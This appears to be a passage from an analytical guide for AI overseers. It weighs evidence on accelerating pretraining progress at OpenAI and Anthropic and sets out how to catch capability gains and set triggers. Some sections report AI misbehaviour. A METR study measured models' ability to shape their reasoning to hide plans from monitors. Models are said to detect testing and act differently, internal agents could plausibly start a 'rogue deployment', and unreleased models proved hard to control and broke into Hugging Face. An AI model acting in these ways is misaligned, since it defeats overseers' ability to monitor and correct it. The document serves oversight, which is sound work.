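One weakness is that the table treats every row as separate evidence, even if several have the same origin. A 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin found that neither Heuer's method nor a structured use of Bayes' theorem, the formula above, helped people deal with related evidence.

Adjusting the analysts' probabilities arithmetically afterwards did help. People often give competing explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If an analyst gives four explanations 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the total is 140%, and dividing each by 1.4 gives 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%. In the 2018 study, a more sophisticated correction of this kind, followed by averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. An overseer should therefore use Heuer's table to find out which evidence matters and what is missing, then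 choose between explanations by averaging separate probabilities from several people rather than by adding up the marks in the table.

### Probability and confidence

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

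The current US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives each expression a range:

| Expression | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence in an estimate separately from its probability, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. You can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give a 50% chance that an unreleased model can break into a bank, but with low confidence, because one good test could move the estimate to 5% or 95%. The directive forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two.

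AI companies follow no such rule. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes an early November filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for the pace of progress. "May" is compatible with almost any probability. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Thirteen models and a sudden drop

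On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 ≈ 1.03. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI calls this number log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.8, which means the model's uncertainty was about the same as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

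OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On a passage of 100 tokens, the difference between 0.91 and 0.76 means that the newer model gives the correct text a probability about three million times (e¹⁵) as high as GPT-4 does.

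*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains why OpenAI disclosed this information. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to base safety standards on it. Companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. A disclosure that helps a company's competitors is more believable than a boast, so a grade of B2 (usually reliable source, probably true report) seems fair. Raising the 2 to a 1 would require independent confirmation, which nobody outside OpenAI can provide because nobody else has both the models and the text.

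Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out OpenAI's newest internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of about four to ten times, depending on the method.

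Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new pace and almost three years at the old one, so when those abilities would arrive depends heavily on whether the new pace lasts.

### Four explanations

**AI-assisted research.** If AI systems now do much of the research at OpenAI, they may have found better ways to train models. The best evidence for this comes from another company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's October assessment of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

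This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI is a different company, and less firm than the headline suggests. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, gives another interpretation. The public capability index shows one doubling of OpenAI's pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and one doubling of Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

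Timing is another problem for this explanation. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. A model released in February 2026 therefore depended on research from 2025, when AI assistants were much weaker. AI could still have contributed to the drop later in 2026, but it probably didn't cause the trend to turn in February.

gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed the problem with Spud and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

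OpenAI's figures fit this account well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, with a loss of about 0.876. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, only matched that figure, so the early part of the 2026 decline returned loss to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

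METR's ratio is large partly because it divides by the very small rate of improvement in this slow period. If we track only the lowest loss so far and date the 0.76 model to October 2026, the record fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to the 0.76 model. That is a fourfold speed-up instead of a sevenfold one.

A scaling law gives another comparison. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and efficiency together improve ninefold, so a loss of 0.90 should become

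0.90 × 9^(−0.05) ≈ 0.81

The expected drop is 0.09 a year. OpenAI's old pace of 0.022 was about a quarter of that, while its new pace of 0.156 is equivalent to about 1.7 normal years of progress in compute and efficiency in one year. This is only a rough guide, because the exponent came from much smaller models trained on web text and the formula ignores the part of any text that no model could predict. But it suggests that the slow years are at least as odd as the fast one.

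**More compute.** OpenAI may have started training on far more hardware. Under the same scaling law, a drop of 0.156 in a year requires the product of compute and efficiency to grow about 45-fold. If efficiency improved by its usual factor of three, OpenAI would have needed about 15 times as much compute as the year before.

No company could sustain that for long, but it could happen once. If the compute available for training tripled every year and OpenAI hadn't used the increase for two years, the compute it used could have risen 27-fold in the third. gw's account includes a "compute overhang" of this kind, so the explanations of catching up and more compute partly overlap.

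Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that the growth of training compute did not speed up at Anthropic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for the 13 models, so the best evidence against this explanation is again about Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

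One possible explanation is a flaw in the data or the fit. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Companies have been training models on more code, so newer ones may be better at predicting code without being better in general. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Code from a single company also tends to reuse the same conventions, so a model trained on related code would predict it more easily.

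Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the study's conclusions. OpenAI may train its models on a different mix, but these results make code a less likely explanation.

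OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a passage had 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and has 900 under the new one. A model that predicts the passage as well as before has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. This would hide progress in 2024, making the old trend look too flat and METR's ratio too high, but the recent decline would still be real.

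### The evidence in a table

In the table, "++" means the explanation strongly predicts the evidence, "+" means the two are compatible, and "−" means the evidence counts against the explanation.

| Evidence | AI-assisted research | Catching up | More compute | Flaw in data or fit | Helps to choose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models made major discoveries in mathematics | + | + | + | − | Only against a flaw |
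| OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | + | ++ | + | + | A little |
| Brockman described Spud as two years of research | + | ++ | + | − | Yes, but weak source |
| Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly | + | − | + | − | Yes |
| Anthropic's compute growth did not speed up | + | + | − | + | Yes, if OpenAI is similar |
| METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's speed-up | ++ | + | + | + | A little |
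| Code and other text gave similar results for downloadable models | + | + | + | − | Only against a flaw |
| Capability indices show no break in early 2026 | − | − | − | + | Towards a flaw, unless METR can explain it |

The discoveries in mathematics are the most impressive item but one of the least useful for choosing between the explanations in the first three columns, because they would have happened whether a person, an AI or a larger computer was responsible for the better model. Three of the rows are about Anthropic, so one unusual feature of that company could make all three misleading to an overseer.

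Anthropic's loss curve is one of the most informative pieces of evidence, because OpenAI's backlog can't explain why a competitor also sped up. However, Techkoll reports that METR thinks the change at Anthropic looks smaller partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports the view that much of OpenAI's sevenfold ratio comes from its own slow years, but a smaller speed-up at both companies still needs explaining.

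The choice between catching up and AI-assisted research as the main cause can depend on how much weight one remark gets. Suppose the two explanations start at equal odds, Brockman's remark was three times as likely if OpenAI was catching up, and Anthropic's faster decline was twice as likely if AI assistance was the cause. The odds become 3 to 2 in favor of catching up, or a 60% chance that it was the main cause. If executives say such things so often that the remark was only 1.2 times as likely, that chance drops to about 38%. A single remark by an executive promoting a model shouldn't have this much influence on policy.

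In the language of Directive 203, OpenAI's pretraining very likely did speed up in 2026. The end of a slow period is likely the largest cause of the sevenfold ratio. There is a roughly even chance that AI-assisted research contributed substantially by the autumn. Confidence in the first judgment is moderate, because OpenAI's figures come from one small sample of code but the models' other achievements support them. Confidence in the other two is low, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used or where the improvements came from.

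### Why other measures show no break

Two other measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, the MCI, show no break in early 2026, although a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining might be expected to show up in them.

The opposite happened in 2024. As Epoch AI found, its index and METR's time horizons sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's chief science officer, the same Jared Kaplan who worked on scaling laws, made much of this on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki and released Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

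| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

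Companies calculate loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains at that stage. Loss also doesn't capture the benefit of reasoning step by step, since the model has to predict each token of the test text directly. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but one with a moderate loss could be even more capable.

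According to Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a related explanation in a December 5 note. They suggested that models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they benefit from producing more of it while working on a problem. The balance between these abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. Both capability indices let models produce as much text as is useful, so a gain in either ability can raise the score. The researchers called their explanation a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less than its reports.

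The idea fits the history. If OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from longer reasoning and its gains in 2026 mostly from better prediction, the index could have risen steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. In that case, the missing break in the indices would be much weaker evidence of a flaw in OpenAI's data. The sevenfold ratio would also describe only one part of AI development, and an overseer shouldn't report it as a sevenfold speed-up in AI.

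However, an explanation that lets two abilities change separately could account for nearly any difference between loss and a benchmark index after the fact. The researchers could test it by scoring the same models without letting them reason step by step. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026, because they would depend more on prediction. If they show no break, a flaw in OpenAI's figures becomes more likely.

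### Loss as the basis for a limit

Pachocki's proposal depends more on whether loss is the right thing to limit than on why loss fell. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects efficiency gains, which a count of operations misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued that these gains are a large part of faster AI research. A company can also measure loss before it spends months on the later stages of training, so a limit on it would take effect early.

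Kaplan raised three objections to a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a company can change the number by altering its training or the test format, and a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The OpenAI figures illustrate the first objection, since a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

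Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss could slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on the public capability index rose 6.9 points a year for models with the same loss and 13.3 points a year for the best models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the most advanced companies are similar, freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a limit would probably put more effort into everything else. Ivanov still considers halving the pace better than doing nothing, and possibly the right amount.

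The limit might also be easy to evade. Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A company could evade the limit more subtly by choosing a test text that its model predicts badly, or by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and continuing with data it classes as a later stage. An overseer would need to fix the test text and inspect the whole training process.

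Kaplan wants to combine a measure of general capability after all training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. This covers more of the danger than a single number, but it would be slower and depend more on judgement. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, then advance quickly when it ended. Loss seems useful for warning that a more capable model is coming, but not for proving that a model is safe to build.

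### What further data would decide

OpenAI could settle part of the dispute with records it already has. Raschka wants to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, more compute explains the change, but if they have a much lower loss for the same compute, better methods explain it. The start date of each training run would also help, because release dates depend on decisions about when to launch as well as on research.

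To test for a flaw in the data, OpenAI could measure loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, on several kinds of text that appeared after its newest model was trained. An outside evaluator could choose the texts and keep them secret. Each company now uses its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. To address this, Anthropic and OpenAI could each run the other's test.

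Separating AI assistance from a backlog of human ideas is harder. OpenAI could list the ten changes that lowered loss the most, with when someone first proposed each one and a record of what AI contributed. If most of the ideas date from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI was catching up. If AI systems proposed or tested most of them in 2026, AI assistance becomes a much stronger explanation. An auditor could check the list without publishing the ideas.

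Even without OpenAI's help, the next few models will provide evidence. From a loss of 0.76, six months at METR's new pace would bring it down to about 0.68, compared with about 0.72 for normal progress under the scaling law and about 0.75 for a return to the old pace. If catching up was the main cause, loss should soon settle near 0.72 or above. A loss of 0.68 or lower would favour AI assistance as the explanation, provided OpenAI hasn't greatly increased its compute again. Pachocki, METR and gw could each write down a forecast before OpenAI publishes the number.

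## Capability gains that no announcement reveals

Outsiders know how quickly OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling only because the company published the figures. Most of the checks described so far test whether an announcement is exaggerated. An overseer who becomes good at applying them will raise fewer false alarms but can still miss a capability that a company doesn't disclose, or one that develops too gradually for anyone to announce.

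### Models that only the developer uses

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

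The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people connected to two companies may be describing the same few test results. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Some evidence of what such models can do is also public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

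The article contains no scores, so an overseer can't use it to judge how far ahead the internal models are. METR's regular tests don't help either, since the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covered public models. A policy that applies only at release could let a company use a model for months after it crossed a threshold.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside measurements of unreleased models come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

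METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

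With Anthropic's internal models on the graph, the data no longer support the argument that Mythos was a single step and that the pace was the same before and after it. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this. Including the internal models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

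Even with the internal models, the shape of the curve is debatable. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a step at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which fitted the points well. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

The evidence Anthropic redacted might settle such questions. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but readers can't see most of its reasons. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

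METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Two versions of one Anthropic document show how much redaction can matter to an overseer. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's threshold for the pace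 of progress is a doubling, so a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its own staff did.

### Did reasoning training arrive late?

The main criticism of METR's conclusion is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning in late 2025, a year after OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up on the public index was almost entirely due to OpenAI, which took the lead. If AI assistants had since doubled the whole field's pace again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled only once.

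METR partly allows for this in its report. It thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, and its 80% figure concerns the current pace.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. This doesn't answer nostalgebraist, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may have ruled this out, but readers can't tell. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their favoured explanation was a factor other than AI, and dprkay points out that Anthropic redacted the name of that factor too.

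*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), also on LessWrong, makes a second argument from figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a large effect at OpenAI too. This is a fair but weak reason for doubt, because the number of experiments depends on available computing power, and AI could help researchers choose better experiments without running more.

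Cotra's reasoning can be used to check whether METR's figure is at least consistent with what Anthropic's staff report. Cotra assumes that better methods account for only part of progress, so doubling the overall pace means finding them two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in that search, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Allowing for the easy ideas running out, Cotra arrives at about ten times, compared with the roughly twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

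A twelvefold productivity gain would multiply the pace by 1.6 if doubling it takes a 40-fold gain, as Anthropic calculated in April, or by 2.3 if doubling it takes an eightfold gain, as Redwood Research suggested. Both results are within METR's interval, although staff estimates like these tend to be too high.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. An overseer could check sooner by asking Anthropic what share of compute it used on reinforcement learning for each model since 2024. A sharp rise in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation.

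### What the law requires about unreleased models

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

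The company decides what to assess and gives the state only a summary, so the state learns about the risks of internal models but not necessarily about their abilities. A company might comply with the law by reporting that "risk remains low" without disclosing that a model had doubled its score on a hacking test.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Commission may therefore know that a large model is coming without knowing what it can do. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and to submit a full report before putting the model on the market. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and its duties concern models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only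 in its San Francisco offices may never fall under them.

A more useful report on internal use would include the date staff first got access to the model, its results on the tests tied to each threshold, and how many copies were running with what permissions. Someone outside the company would need to check it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

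METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Public reports wouldn't provide evidence about a model that never leaves the company, so an overseer would have to rely much more on the company's report.

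### Small releases that add up

Suppose a policy requires a full safety assessment once a model is more than 15 points better than the last assessed model. The overseer investigates any release that gains 5 points or more over the previous one. The developer then makes six releases, each 3 points better than the last.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
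| Gain over the previous release | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain over the last assessed model | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

The sixth release is past the limit, but no release has triggered the 5-point alarm. The cumulative-sum test described earlier might not help, because it detects departures from the trend, and there are none if 3 points per release is the normal pace.

These numbers are realistic for late 2026. dprkay puts the current trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, so 3 points is about five and a half weeks of progress. Between September and November, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, then Opus 5.5, then Mythos 5.2. If releases continued at that rate and each set a new record by 3 points, the company would pass the 15-point limit in a little over seven months, even though no single release looked like a jump.

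The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference model, usually the last one that had a full assessment. This also reduces noise. If a comparison between two models has a standard error of 2 points, a gain of 3 could easily be luck, but a gain of 18 over the reference model is too large to be luck, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 22. Adding up six announced gains from different tests to reach the same 18 points would give a standard error of 4.9 points (2 × √6) and an interval of about 8 to 28.

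The overseer should move the reference only after a new full assessment, since moving it at any other time resets the count to zero. The developer also has to keep the old model available for testing, and the test has to be hard enough that the new model doesn't get everything right. When a test becomes too easy, an index such as the ECI can link it to a harder one. But a general index could hide a steady improvement in one dangerous skill, so the comparison should use a separate test for each threshold.

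Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a rule of this kind. It called for a new full assessment once effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) had increased fourfold since the last one, or once six months of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic later called a ninefold yearly gain normal, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

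### Gains after release

A model can also become more capable in practice after its release, because people build better harnesses for it or spend more on each task. For example, OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to the model.

In July, METR proposed measuring the effect of spending with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The agents METR tested had horizons between zero and about $3,000.

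A tester who stopped at $500 could therefore have concluded that the best agents were better than people, but would have concluded the opposite after continuing to $10,000. The study also gives some reason to doubt that extra spending would bring unlimited gains, because returns fell quickly. METR thought its harness was inefficient, but expected a better one mainly to make the same improvements cheaper. However, METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do better than either alone.

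Falling costs can take a model past a capability threshold without a new release from its developer. Suppose a model completes 32% of the tasks in a hacking test at $500 per task, and every doubling of the budget adds 6 percentage points. It would reach a 50% threshold at $4,000 per task. If better harnesses and lower prices halve the cost of the same work every four months, then a year after release $500 buys what $4,000 bought at launch, and the model meets the threshold on the original budget.

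Budgets are rising too. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that by mid-August, a researcher at the company's 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At that rate, $500 covers about half an hour of an eight-hour day. If the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of their list price, as dprkay suggests they might, a test limited to $500 is even less like how the company uses its own models.

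An overseer can find these gains by retesting released models on a schedule. Each retest should use the best harness then available and several budgets, to produce a curve instead of a single score. Running the original harness as well would show whether the developer had quietly changed the model. The EU Code already calls for signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. That interval seems reasonable for most models, but in the example above an overseer would detect the crossing up to six months late, so a model close to a threshold needs more frequent tests.

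### Weak elicitation

A developer may also miss a capability because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Such a miss is hard to detect because the test result looks like good news.

METR tested whether models can follow instructions about what to write in their step-by-step reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its plans from people monitoring it. Four models succeeded 2.9% of the time on average. After a small amount of extra training on similar instructions, they succeeded 8.8% of the time on tasks unlike those in the training. Someone who had tested only the original models would have underestimated the ability by a factor of three. The final rate was still low, so this isn't evidence that the models could already evade monitoring reliably.

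Testers can check whether they are underestimating a model by recording how its score rises with the effort they put in. If the score goes from 20% to 35% in the first week of work on the model's harness and from 35% to 44% in the second, a third week might well take it past 50%, so the testers should report "at least 44%". If the score stays at 44% for three more weeks, they can be more confident that they are near the limit. A second team starting from scratch provides a further check, because the first may have overlooked something.

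Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a low score may not show what they would do in real use.

To find any of this in time, outsiders need access to the model before release, and ideally permission to train it further. The EU Code asks signatories to match the effort realistic attackers would make, and to use qualified outside evaluators unless none can be found or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Some companies have gone beyond pre-launch testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the first half of the year. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

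### Secrecy and cost

Developers object to disclosure mainly because it helps their competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument even for someone who cares only about safety, because a published training method could speed up every company at once. It applies much less to test scores, which show how capable a company's models are but not how it trained them. It also doesn't justify withholding evidence from a government that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this kind of information. The public would still have to trust the government's account of what it found, and confidential reports can leak.

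METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. That is a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size, though it might not be for a small developer. The delay matters more, because at the pace of releases in autumn 2026, an eleven-week review of each model would still be under way when the next model came out, and perhaps the one after that. An overseer could therefore run a short, fixed set of tests on every new model, including internal ones, and save the long reviews for models that are much more capable than the last one assessed.

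## Setting triggers when the evidence is uncertain

Even with short tests on every new model and long reviews of the strongest ones, an overseer will rarely be certain that a model has crossed a threshold. Somebody still has to decide whether to act, and waiting for more evidence is also a decision. The right choice depends on how likely the jump is and how harmful it would be to act on a false alarm or to miss a real jump.

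### When acting is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a jump is real. If the overseer acts and there was no jump, the false alarm costs F, which includes delayed products and research that people couldn't do. If the overseer waits and the jump was real, the miss costs M, the harm that acting would have prevented. On average,

cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

cost of waiting = p × M

Acting is therefore cheaper when

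p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss cost the same, the overseer should act once a jump is more likely than not. Suppose that restricting a model for two months costs $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. A miss then costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the probability needed to act falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. If the restriction would prevent only half of that damage, the probability rises to 9.1%. Less effective safeguards therefore need stronger evidence to justify them.

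These costs are hard to estimate, as the tenfold range for global cybercrime losses suggests. If a miss could cost from 6 to 60 times as much as a false alarm, the minimum probability that justifies acting could be anywhere from 14% down to 1.6%. But an overseer who thinks a jump has a 20% chance of being real doesn't need the exact ratio, because 20% is above that whole range.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to settle such decisions alone. The cost rule can be used in the same way. An overseer should apply it when writing the trigger, because a company about to launch a product will find reasons to think that F is large and M is small.

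### What one alarm is worth, and two

Suppose an overseer checks the pace of progress every quarter and believes it has changed twice in the past five years. That is 2 checks in 20, a base rate of 10%. The breakpoint method described earlier raised a false alarm 38% of the time in simulations, and we can assume it detects 80% of real changes.

In 1,000 such checks, there are 100 real changes, and the method detects 80 of them. It also raises about 342 false alarms in the other 900. When the method raises an alarm, there is therefore a 19% chance that the change is real (80 of 422 alarms).

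If a second test detects 80% of real changes, has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and makes errors independently of the first test, it confirms 64 of the 80 correct alarms and 34 of the 342 false ones. When both tests raise an alarm, the chance of a real change is 64/98, or 65%.

| First test | Second test | Chance of a real change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | Not run | 3.5% |
| Alarm | Not run | 19% |
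| Alarm | No alarm | 4.9% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 65% |

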